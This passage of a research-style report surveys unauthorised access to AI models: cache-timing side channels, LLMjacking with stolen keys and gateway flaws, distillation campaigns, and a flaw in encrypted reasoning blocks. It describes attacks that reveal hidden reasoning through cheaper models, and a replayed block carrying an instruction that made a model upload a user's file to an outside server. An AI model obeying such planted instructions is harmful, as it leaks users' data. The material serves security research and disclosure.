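The defence that Yan and Zhang call provable relies on a measurement of how similar delayed cache hits and misses are. After 20 repeated timings, a classifier scored 0.53 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is guessing. From this score, they calculate a leak of at most 0.06 bits per request, so an attacker would need about 17 requests to answer one yes-or-no question. But a better classifier might find a larger leak, so the measurement can't establish a maximum. A classifier that used the time between later tokens scored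 0.63 on the largest model. The same calculation gives 0.26 bits per request, or about four requests for each yes-or-no answer.

Mirage has other gaps. It keeps a separate count for each registered user, so an attacker with many accounts could apparently make an undelayed guess from each one. By default, it treats system prompts as harmless, although a provider can mark particular ones as sensitive. Yan and Zhang also exclude token counts from their guarantee. If the provider reports how many tokens came from the cache, delaying the reply does not hide a cache hit. In Fahey's test of Groq through OpenRouter, the timing differences were below the detection threshold, but the cached-token counts showed that the cache was shared.

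## How outsiders reach endpoints without permission, 2024–2026

The researchers who tested prompt caches used their own accounts, as most people who study model endpoints do. Since at least 2024, criminals have been running the same models through other people's accounts, which security researchers call LLMjacking. Most of them wanted free use of expensive models, or something to sell. The same access could also help someone learn about a model, but how much depends on how they got in.

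### Stolen keys and cloud credentials

Developers often write API keys into their programs and forget about them. Le Café du Geek's *LLMjacking* reports that, in one case Google investigated, an attacker collected companies' keys from public pages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* reports that newer data-stealing malware searches developers' computers for the settings files of AI tools, which often hold paid keys in plain text.

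Credentials for a company's cloud account can be more useful to a thief than an API key, because the big cloud companies sell storage, computing and access to language models through the same accounts. A company may create a credential so that one program can read some files, without noticing that the credential can also switch on a language model. A thief who finds it can then run a model that the company has never used.

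Sysdig, a cloud-security company, published the first account of such an attack in May 2024 and coined the word LLMjacking. The attackers had broken into a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and copied its cloud credentials. They used these to try to reach Claude models through Amazon's cloud. Their tools could check credentials for ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and the gateway OpenRouter. During these checks they ran no real queries and only found out what each credential could do and what its usage limits were.

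Cloud companies usually keep these models switched off until the customer asks for them. Sysdig called this a "speed bump", because approval is often automatic or needs only a short form. By September 2024, attackers were trying to switch the models on.

To show what an attack might cost, Sysdig worked out the most that a thief could spend on Claude 2 in a day. Amazon's limit was 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, and 1,000 tokens cost an average of $0.016. With four regions running all day, the cost in dollars is

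$$\frac{500{,}000}{1{,}000} \times 0.016 \times 60 \times 24 \times 4 = 46{,}080$$

This is a worst-case estimate, not an actual bill. It assumes equal numbers of input and output tokens, which had different prices. The figure would be $23,040 if all the tokens were input and $69,120 if all were output.

### The resale trade

Even in the first case, Sysdig found signs that the attackers meant to sell their access. They had used a reverse proxy, a program that could forward requests from many users with a pool of stolen credentials, without revealing the credentials to those users.

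Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) covers several more months of the attackers' activity and reports over 85,000 requests to Amazon's model service. About 61,000 came within three hours on 11 July, and another 15,000 on 24 July. Sysdig estimated that a thief using Claude 3 Opus, a newer and more expensive model, could cost the victim over $100,000 a day.

Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, published *The Rise of LLMJacking* on 2 November 2026. It covers attacks on financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. According to Infosecurity Magazine, charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut the attackers off. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes the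 charges as "six digits in six minutes", but it quotes nothing from Google that supports that speed.

Most of these attackers got in with stolen cloud credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*. A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 entered one victim's cloud through a misconfigured service account, which is an account for a program. It also set up a fake sign-up page for a group of LLM users and tricked visitors into pasting data that contained an active access token. Such a token shows that its owner has already logged in, so a thief can use it without the password or the second check on a phone.

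Some groups now specialise in breaking in, while others run what Google calls "LLM Mixers", gateways that pool stolen keys, meter each customer's use, hide where requests come from, and sell access to subscribers. In Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*, Jamie Collier of Google's threat group says his team had seen only a few LLMjacking incidents at the start of 2026 but saw "a real ecosystem" emerging by November.

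One mixer, Jet Night, sells an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250. An attacker who supplied Jet Night with stolen keys made over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. About 16,000 subscribers' monthly payments would be needed to cover that bill, so Google is probably right that the service can make a profit only with stolen keys. Jet Night has announced several outages, which Google attributes to victims revoking their keys.

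If those 500,000 calls account for the whole bill, each one cost almost $2. At the Claude 2 price in Sysdig's estimate, $2 would have bought about 125,000 tokens, so the customers were probably sending very long prompts or using very expensive models. The short test queries that researchers use to measure a model would have cost much less.

An incident in May 2026 shows how quickly resale customers can arrive. According to Business Standard's *LLMJacking*, the security company CrowdStrike investigated an intruder who started with one long-lasting cloud key. The account's settings at first blocked access to the models, but the intruder raised the account's permissions and completed the steps for model access. Nearly 200,000 requests followed in two minutes, until the cloud service's rate limits slowed them. The requests varied in length and went to several models in several regions, and CrowdStrike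 thinks many came from the intruder's customers.

Sysdig has also written about Operation Bizarre Bazaar, the first LLMjacking campaign with a clear marketplace for resale. Reported discounts vary widely. Techzine reports 40 to 60 per cent in the first large-scale campaign, while Google's researchers have seen up to 97 per cent, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article. At 97 per cent off, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promise free replacements if the AI company blocks the account.

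Yet the average price of an AI account on underground forums more than doubled in 2026. These figures may describe different goods, since Collier says criminals pay little for an individual's account but will pay for a company's.

### Servers that anyone can use

Some companies run language models on their own machines, often with Ollama, a program for running models whose weights are public. On a private network, such a server may not need a login. If its owner connects it to the internet without adding one, anyone who finds it can use the model without a key.

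According to Le Café du Geek, Google's November report describes attackers who searched for exposed Ollama servers and installed their own models on them. The attackers could change which models a server ran, which gave them more control than any API customer has. They used the servers for free computing and had no need to extract information from models they had installed themselves.

Others did much the same in company clouds. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that an alleged Chinese espionage group, UNC6508, appears to have run open-weight models inside clouds it had broken into, which kept its prompts away from the companies that monitor commercial APIs. ITmedia describes a case in which an attacker entered a company's Google Cloud account with a GitHub token that a developer had exposed by mistake. The attacker switched on Google's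 Gemini service and set up a gateway open to the internet, then ran the company's own data through an AI system and rented powerful processors, all at the company's expense.

An exposed server would reveal more if it held a company's own model. Little about a public model is secret, but many companies retrain public models on private data, and the retrained weights may sit on the same machine that answers requests. An intruder who can read that machine's files can copy the weights without using any of the methods in the earlier sections.

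Outsiders can also get into a protected server by using a publicly known key. The documentation for the LiteLLM gateway includes an example administrator key. The security company Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways exposed to the internet, and 294 of them (9.6 per cent) accepted the example key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026). Their owners had presumably copied the example and never changed it. The key gave access to the provider keys stored in the gateway, and in Wiz's tests it also provided a way into the owner's cloud account.

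### Flaws in gateway software

Even a carefully configured gateway can be vulnerable. In one intrusion that Google describes, the attacker already had ordinary LiteLLM access keys and used a flaw in the software (CVE-2026-40217) to turn them into administrator credentials. Google doesn't give the affected versions, according to Le Café du Geek.

The gateway correctly identified an ordinary user but then let that user become an administrator. This was a failure of authorisation, the step that decides what an identified user may do. The damage is worse than with a single stolen key because the gateway holds keys for several providers and handles all its users' prompts.

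A criminal group known as TeamPCP, which Google calls UNC6780, had already tampered with LiteLLM in March 2026. Companies could let the attackers in by installing the software, so the group did not have to attack gateways one at a time. The group has since compromised other widely used packages and spread a program that steals credentials.

An intruder who controlled a gateway would mainly learn how its owner uses models: which providers it pays, which model handles which task, and what instructions its applications send. These can be valuable secrets, but they belong to the gateway's owner rather than the provider, which still returns only what it would return to any customer. An intruder who obtained the gateway's provider key could also test guesses against any prompt cache that the gateway's users share, though nobody has reported this.

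### The Claude Mythos Preview case

The best-known case of unauthorised access to a withheld model is that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026. Bloomberg reported that month that people outside those organisations had been using the model since the day it launched. Bloomberg's account of how they gained access came from an anonymous source.

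According to that source, the group reached the model through an outside vendor's computing environment, using the access of a person who worked for a contractor. They guessed the model's location from what they knew about where Anthropic had put earlier models. Some of this knowledge came from a data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with people to write and check training material.

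Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. Both accounts can be true, because people who entered through a vendor would not have had to break into Anthropic's systems. But the only public evidence for the launch-day access, the contractor's role and the guess is the anonymous source's account.

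Anyone who has a model's address normally still needs the server to accept their credential and then confirm that their account may use that particular model. The guess drew attention because it makes the model sound badly hidden.

If the anonymous source is right, the contractor's access satisfied the first check and the guess satisfied the second. The third should still have stopped the group. Perhaps the contractor's account had permission to use every model in the environment, though the job required only some of them. Or perhaps the vendor's system forwarded requests under the vendor's own credentials, as gateways do, so Anthropic checked only whether the vendor could use the model. Either mistake would fit the report, and making the address harder to guess would not have fixed it.

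Unlike a key for a publicly sold model, this route gave the group access they could not have bought. They could see how Mythos Preview behaved before the public could, and could in principle have timed its answers or counted its tokens. The 2024 methods would not have revealed its width, because they need log probabilities or a logit bias, and Anthropic's API offers neither. Neither Bloomberg's source nor Anthropic described any attempt to work out the model's size or design.

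### What each route could add to extraction

| Route | What goes wrong | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key or cloud credential | The server trusts whoever holds the secret | Queries at another's expense and under another's name |
| Open self-hosted server | The server asks for no secret, or accepts one from the manual | Control of settings, and perhaps the weights |
| Flaw in a gateway | An ordinary user can become an administrator | Provider keys, and other users' prompts |
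| Contractor's account | The account opens more than the job requires | A model that is not on sale |

Free queries matter less than one might expect from the huge bills. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues never needed more than $800 to measure a model's width. Any company interested in a rival's model could afford that and would have little reason to commit a crime to save the money.

Copying a model's behaviour takes far more queries. Techzine reports that extraction campaigns against Google's models have sometimes exceeded 100 million prompts. Jet Night's supplier would need about 67 days to make that many calls at its usual pace. The victim in that case faced a bill of nearly $1 million after less than eight hours. A thief would need a steady supply of new keys to keep going, and the mixers, who have one, need it for their paying customers.

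A stolen key lets its user pose as another customer, which may matter more than the money saved, especially to a company that the provider would refuse to serve. A provider that looks for suspicious patterns of queries has to connect the requests that belong together, and stolen keys scatter them among real customers with ordinary histories. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers who look for anonymous access to the best models. But people can also hide without breaking into anything, by opening accounts under false names, as those behind the large distillation campaigns of 2025 and 2026 did.

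For measuring side channels, access through a reseller is worse than a legitimate account paid for directly with the provider. Every request passes through the mixer, which adds delay and noise to the timing. The mixer may also switch between keys, regions and providers from one request to the next, and can remove metadata. The buyer can't be sure which model is answering. According to TechRadar, one attacker in Google's report offered several companies' models under the invented name D1337-KAIROS.

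### What intruders did with their access

Sysdig could read some of the attackers' prompts in 2024 because some attackers didn't notice that the account was recording them. About 95 per cent of these prompts involved role-play. Four-fifths were in English and a tenth were in Korean. One user wanted help with a puzzle. Another, apparently a student at a Russian university, wanted help with a project about a chatbot for timetables and grades. Sanctions had made the models hard to buy in Russia, and stolen access let people there use them anyway.

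These percentages may not describe attackers in general. Nearly nine in ten of the requests that Sysdig counted came on two days, so a few resellers' customers could account for most of them. The sample would also miss more careful attackers. Still, the prompts fit what investigators found later. Google says LLMjacking aims to make money and take over computing resources. CrowdStrike adds a motive it calls cost harvesting, where attackers use the models mainly to run up the victim's bill.

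Several reports mention the model itself only as a possible target for intruders. In its first account, Sysdig called extracting training data "another possible motivation" but gave no example. ITmedia warns that unauthorised access can lead to the loss of intellectual property through model extraction, but the case it describes in detail involves stolen computing and data.

Sysdig's September 2024 report describes a script that an attacker had asked a language model to write, which queried Claude 3 Opus repeatedly. The script made Claude write both sides of imaginary conversations, discarded any that included a refusal or mentioned AI, and saved the rest in a folder whose name marked them as uncurated. This would be a sensible way to build a training set for another model, particularly one that should not sound like an AI. Sysdig presents the script only as an example of attackers using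 AI to improve their tools, and doesn't report that anyone trained a model on the results. Anyone who did would have copied some of Claude's behaviour but learned nothing about its size or weights.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a rise in attempts to copy Google's models. According to SecurityBrief UK, these attempts came through legitimate access such as APIs rather than break-ins. Private companies and researchers were often responsible. Google had not seen the most capable hacking groups, which usually work for governments, attack frontier models directly.

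Intruders have stolen whole models by copying the files, so they didn't need to infer anything from an endpoint's answers. According to SiliconANGLE, Google's report of 8 September 2026 covers several extortion cases in which attackers stole models, code and prompts from technology, healthcare and media companies. One healthcare company lost drug research and a model of its own to a group that threatened to publish both unless the company paid. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that the espionage group UNC6508 has targeted AI research at universities and at medical and military institutes in North America.

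None of these investigations documents anyone using stolen access to an endpoint to work out a model's width, depth, parameter count or weights. This is fairly weak evidence that it has never happened, because companies usually discover LLMjacking through the bill, and even the most expensive width measurement of 2024 would have added less than 1 per cent to a bill of $100,000 a day. Large-scale copying of a model's behaviour would show up in the charges, but if nobody had recorded the prompts, an investigator could easily mistake it for resale.

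## How hidden reasoning and model behaviour are copied, 2025–2026

Since 2025, AI companies have accused competitors of copying their models' behaviour on a large scale. They say the competitors mostly used accounts opened under false names, and sometimes used stolen keys. The competitors wanted both the models' answers and the reasoning behind them, which providers had begun to hide. In 2026, researchers found a way to read much of that hidden reasoning with ordinary paid access.

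### Training one model on another's answers

Distillation starts with a list of prompts. The copier sends them to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to predict the answers token by token. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training adjusts the student to reduce

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $q$ is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. If the student gives that token a probability of 0.2, it adds 1.61 to the total. If training raises the probability to 0.8, it adds only 0.22. The formula needs the teacher's text and nothing else about the teacher, so the copier can do without its weights, its logits and its size. The student can even have a different design.

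Copying a model's behaviour takes a lot of text and, unlike measuring its width, has no natural end. An answer about tax law teaches the student model little about debugging a program, so the copier has to collect examples of every skill they want to copy. AI companies routinely copy their own models this way to make cheaper versions.

The teacher's hidden reasoning is especially useful for training because it shows how the teacher reached the answer. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov sent 10,000 prompts to GPT-5.4 mini and trained a separate model to guess its full reasoning from its answers and short summaries. A small open model trained with the guessed reasoning solved 76.0 per cent of the problems in a mathematics test, compared with 68.4 per cent when trained on answers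 alone. The guesses were only approximations, so genuine reasoning might help more.

### The companies' accounts of distillation

OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models in 2025, after DeepSeek's cheap R1 model had surprised the industry. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic made the same accusation against DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It attributed over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to the three companies. Anthropic also accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators in June, and by September it had accused seven Chinese laboratories.

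| Disclosed | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewording |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering and long tasks |
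| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million | Reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |

The last figure comes from ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news article that does not explain why the figure is five times the June figure. The two figures may cover different periods or different groups of accounts.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the laboratories bought access from proxy services, which run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. OpenAI described similar "third-party routers" in a 12 February letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers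 accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

Spreading requests over many accounts makes each account look ordinary. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*, the Alibaba campaign in the June letter used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That works out at 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 per account, which a single programmer could easily send. Because one request for careful, fully explained data analysis is unremarkable, Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on that request from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

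Anthropic linked the accounts to particular companies using IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers. Metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

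The September accusations are the first described here to connect large-scale copying with stolen credentials. ClawBeat mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys alongside fraudulent accounts. Some laboratories reportedly also bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers, which would let them train on Claude's answers without querying Claude themselves.

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They added StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's earlier list and called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. They also advised American providers to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. A legitimate customer wrongly suspected of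 copying would then get worse answers without knowing why.

### Replies and outside checks

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to requests for comment when Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* and TechInformed covered the February accusations. Alibaba had not replied either when Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's technology. Neither point addresses whether Alibaba ran the accounts.

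Outsiders could not check the February attributions because Anthropic published its conclusions without the account records behind them. In June its spokesperson declined to give details, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it uses the accusations to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for training on song lyrics without a licence, which it defends as fair use.

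The US agencies' account contains at least one dating error. They say DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

Anthropic's claim that coordinated accounts queried Claude millions of times is specific and fits what OpenAI and the agencies describe. How much the copying helped is far less certain. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that the company could not quantify them precisely. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly states that the published figures do not measure how much the Chinese industry as a whole depends on distillation.

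### Why providers encrypted the reasoning

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's real reasoning. The reasoning a model writes before answering is more valuable for copying the model, because an explanation written afterwards may differ from it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stopped returning their models' reasoning in readable form, and customers now get a summary or nothing. Besides helping competitors, the full text could reveal how a model decides to refuse a request, or contain harmful details that the model leaves out of its answer.

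The model still needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues. If it has used a thousand tokens to plan a program, it should not have to plan again after each test of the code. The provider could store the reasoning on its own servers, but storage costs money, and some customers require the provider to keep no data. Providers therefore send the reasoning to the customer as an encrypted reasoning block, which the customer's program sends back with the next request.

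Providers have not published the details of their encryption, but the blocks appear to use a standard method called authenticated encryption with associated data. Let $r$ be the reasoning, $K$ the provider's secret key, $n$ a value used only once, and $a$ some additional data such as a version number. The provider computes

$$(c, t) = \mathrm{Enc}_K(n, r, a)$$

where $c$ is the scrambled reasoning and $t$ is a tag, a short string that depends on everything else. When the block comes back, the server recomputes the tag and rejects the block if the two differ. The customer can't read $r$ without $K$, and can't change $c$ or $a$ without invalidating the tag. The provider thus keeps the reasoning confidential and protects it from alteration without having to store it.

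### A valid block in the wrong conversation

In May 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green described a weekend of experiments on these blocks in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. He found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers rejected any block he had altered, but accepted unaltered blocks in the wrong order, in a different session and even from a different account. The tag proved that the provider had made the block, but nothing tied the block to its original conversation. Green concluded that each provider was probably using one key for all its customers.

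Green tested whether an accepted block affected the model. He had GPT-5.5 reason about a social security number in one session, then put the encrypted block into a new session on another account. The new session's answer included the same number, although nobody had mentioned it there. But when he told the model to keep information secret, it mostly did so even after he moved the block.

Green also found a side channel that does not require reading the block. He gave a model a secret and asked it to do a short calculation if one bit of the secret was 0 and a long one if it was 1. The visible answer was the same in both cases, but the long calculation produced a larger block, a higher reasoning-token count and a slower reply. He tested each of the eight bits of a single byte ten times. At that rate, extracting a hidden prompt of 1,000 one-byte characters would take 80,000 requests, though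 fewer repeats would be needed if the signal were clear.

Green hoped to recover the providers' own system prompts this way but concluded that the models had none when customers used them through the API. When he pressed for one, the models generated plausible fakes. Anyone who claims to have extracted a hidden prompt therefore needs evidence that the prompt exists.

OpenAI told Green that it could not reproduce his report. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn developers in its documentation. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Anthropic's reply to the providers in general, but Green says it came only from Anthropic.

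Panfilov and colleagues then tested how far blocks could travel between models. Strong models had extensive training against revealing their reasoning, but their cheaper siblings often had less. If a provider's cheaper model accepted a stronger model's block, it could be induced to reveal the block's contents. The researchers needed only ordinary API access. In July 2026, they found the following:

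| Provider | Blocks that worked in other models | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Those of five of the six Claude models tested worked in all six | Fable 5's blocks worked only in Fable 5 |
| OpenAI | Those of all six models tested worked in the three GPT-5.6 models | GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini could not use each other's blocks or those of GPT-5.6 |
| Google | Those of all six Gemini models in the main test worked in all six | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did not use blocks from the older 2.5 series |

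In May, Green had found Claude models "fussy" about one another's blocks, so Anthropic may have changed something by July, or the two tests may have differed. The exception for Fable 5 shows that a provider could stop other models from using one model's reasoning while still letting that model use theirs.

### How faithful the recovered text was

Nobody outside the providers had the original reasoning to compare with the recovered text. Panfilov and colleagues instead compared lengths. They gave several models 120 programming problems and recorded the number of reasoning tokens that the provider reported for each answer. They then recovered the reasoning, sent the text back to the original model as ordinary input, and noted how many tokens the provider counted. Their measure was the ratio

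$$\rho = \frac{\text{tokens in the recovered text}}{\text{reasoning tokens reported by the provider}}$$

For most problems it was close to 1, which is good evidence that the cheaper model was reading the block. A model that was making up the reasoning would have no way to match the length of its text to the length of the reasoning in each block.

Matching lengths cannot show that the recovered words are right. For example, "try 17, then check the remainder" could be recovered as "try 19, then check the remainder" with the same token count. A paraphrase could also be about the same length as the original, and an omission could offset an addition elsewhere. In a later analysis, the researchers kept only texts within 5 per cent of the reported length, which still allows a difference of 500 tokens for reasoning of 10,000 tokens.

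Other findings make it unlikely that the recovered reasoning was entirely made up. Some of the recovered GPT-5 reasoning was in clipped, ungrammatical English, much like the hidden reasoning earlier researchers had seen in OpenAI's models. The private details that Panfilov and colleagues found in public transcripts are stronger evidence. Of 704 such details from real users' sessions, 640 also appeared in the visible part of the same conversation. If the cheaper model was given only the encrypted block, as in the paper's main illustration, it could hardly have produced details such as a user's API key by chance.

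The recovered text also raised doubts about the accuracy of the summaries that customers receive. For one competition problem, the summary described Claude Opus 4.8 working through the geometry step by step. In the recovered reasoning, the model recognised the problem and gave the correct answer before working through it. A student model trained on such summaries would learn a tidier method than the one the teacher model used.

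### Secrets in public transcripts

Because blocks worked across accounts, the flaw also exposed people who had published their conversations. Programmers often share transcripts of AI agent sessions, which can include the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and decoded 315,320 blocks. They used a language model to search for private information and counted 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials.

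Many of the personal details were fictitious, because some sessions came from tests in which the agent received an invented identity, including a passport and payment card, so that it could book a flight. The credentials were more worrying, because sessions from real users contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. About 5 per cent of all sessions leaked at least one sensitive item, although only 0.3 per cent of individual blocks did.

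Cleaning a transcript before publishing it could add private information to its hidden reasoning. When a user asked an agent to remove private information, the agent sometimes listed it in the hidden reasoning as a guide to what to delete, and the list remained there after the visible text was clean. In real users' sessions, 64 of the 704 private details appeared only in the hidden reasoning. Users could not inspect the hidden reasoning blocks and could protect themselves only by deleting them.

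An encrypted block from a stranger could also influence a model. In one experiment, the researchers copied a block containing an unwanted instruction into a GPT-5.6 Sol session. When the user asked for a script to edit a presentation, the model wrote one that also uploaded the file to an outside server. Encryption protected the block from alteration, but this didn't prevent the attack because the instruction was already in the block when the provider encrypted it.

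### Tying each block to its context

The simplest fix is to include the customer's account identifier in the associated data $a$. The server then rejects any block sent from an account other than the one it was issued to. This stops strangers from reading published blocks and requires no storage. As with prompt caches, it would not separate users of a gateway who share one provider account.

Account binding does not stop customers from moving their own blocks to a weaker model. Panfilov and colleagues therefore propose tying each block to its session and to the block before it. If $r_n$ is the reasoning in block $n$, the next block's associated data would include

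$$a_{n+1} = H\big(\text{user} \,\|\, \text{session} \,\|\, H(r_n \,\|\, s_2) \,\|\, s_1\big)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $\|$ means joining pieces of data together, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are salts. The paper's notation uses the same letter for the reasoning and the hash, which are separated here. A block taken from another session would have the wrong session identifier, and a block placed after the wrong predecessor would have the wrong hash.

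Programs have good reasons to edit a conversation's history, such as saving space, but edits can prevent the server from checking it. If a program deletes the third of five blocks, the server can no longer check the fourth directly, because the fourth block's associated data depends on the third. Panfilov and colleagues suggest arranging the hashes in a tree and keeping a short value that represents the whole session. The server could then confirm the order of the remaining blocks, but the provider would have to store data for each session, which the original design avoided.

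Customers also switch models partway through a conversation, for instance to finish a simple task more cheaply. The new model needs access to the old one's reasoning, and the attack exploited that access. The proposal permits such switches within a session, so someone who replayed a whole conversation in order could still pass it to a weaker model. That would take more work than reusing a single block and would be easier for the provider to notice. Rejecting every block from another model would prevent this, but customers who switched would lose the earlier reasoning.

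The paper also lists never accepting the same block twice as a desirable property. Taken literally, this would break ordinary conversations, because programs resend earlier blocks with each new request. The server would also need a record of every block it had seen.

Providers could avoid these problems by keeping the reasoning on their own servers and giving the customer only a random identifier, but they would have to pay for the storage and find another arrangement for customers who want no data kept. The model would still have to read its own reasoning to continue a conversation, and someone might persuade it to repeat it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore also recommend training models to refuse such requests.

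The researchers reported the flaw to the affected providers before publishing, and all of the providers acknowledged the report. By August 2026, the same attacks no longer worked. The researchers credit the providers' changes but do not say what these were. Tying blocks to their context, rejecting suspicious requests or training the weaker models to refuse would each have stopped the original attack. The underlying design may therefore be unchanged, even if new blocks are safer. Blocks that people had already published can be made permanently unreadable only by retiring the old keys, which would also prevent customers from resuming old sessions.

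### Did Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 learn from Claude?

Panfilov and colleagues used the recovered reasoning to look for signs of distillation in two open models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.2. In one test, they gave Kimi K3 the first 1 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning on a problem and let it write the rest of the reasoning and the answer. They measured how many short word sequences its answer shared with the start of Claude's answer. For comparison, they ran the same test on Inkling, another open model.

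| Model and type of problem | Overlap with Claude's answer, no help | After 1% of Claude's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, science and mathematics | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Kimi K3, other subjects | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling, science and mathematics | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Inkling, other subjects | 0.239 | 0.241 |

Kimi K3's answers moved towards Claude's on 29 of the 30 problems. When the researchers started Kimi K3 with some of Inkling's reasoning instead, its answers did not move significantly towards Inkling's. This is some evidence against Kimi K3 simply imitating whatever it reads. But its answers already overlapped more with Inkling's than with Claude's before it was given any reasoning, so they had less room to move closer.

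They also looked for memorised text. If a model has probability $p$ of writing a passage in one attempt, the chance of it writing the passage at least once in $k$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^k$. Kimi K3 would have needed around ten billion attempts to reproduce a 16-token passage of Claude's reasoning, so this result gives no evidence of memorisation. Passages from Claude's visible answers were much easier to reproduce. After reading 1 per cent of the reasoning, Kimi K3 would have needed about 400,000 attempts, while Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Flash would each have needed more than 100 trillion.

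A third test covered 90 problems and gave each model only the first four words of another model's reasoning. It measured how well a classifier could distinguish the resulting text from Claude's, with 1 meaning perfect separation and 0.5 meaning chance. Claude's words lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.94 for GLM-5.2 and from 0.99 to 0.97 for Kimi K3, so both models remained easy to tell from Claude. Words from Kimi K2.5, an older Moonshot model, lowered Kimi K3's score to 0.96, slightly further than Claude's had, so the small shift in Kimi K3's reasoning style did not depend on seeing Claude's text.

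Deliberate distillation could explain the similarities, but so could ordinary training data. The web contains a lot of text by Claude, including the published transcripts that the researchers collected, and a company could train on it without querying Claude. Models trained on the same mathematics collections may also pick up the same stock phrases. The recovered reasoning had passed through a smaller Claude model, which may have left traces of its own style. The researchers also had few problems to work with and did not control how outside companies ran the open models. They state that their results cannot establish distillation.

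Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. The results from Panfilov and colleagues don't confirm this either, because they compared Kimi K3 with a different Claude model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was the only Claude model in their July tests whose reasoning no other model could read.

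## How size and identity are estimated from restricted APIs, 2026

Researchers compared Kimi K3 with Claude using reasoning that Anthropic had tried to keep hidden. Other work from 2026 used only what providers return openly and how long answers take. Some researchers tried to estimate the size of secret models, and others tried to identify which model is answering at an endpoint, which matters to anyone who buys access through a reseller.

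### What OpenAI and Anthropic return now

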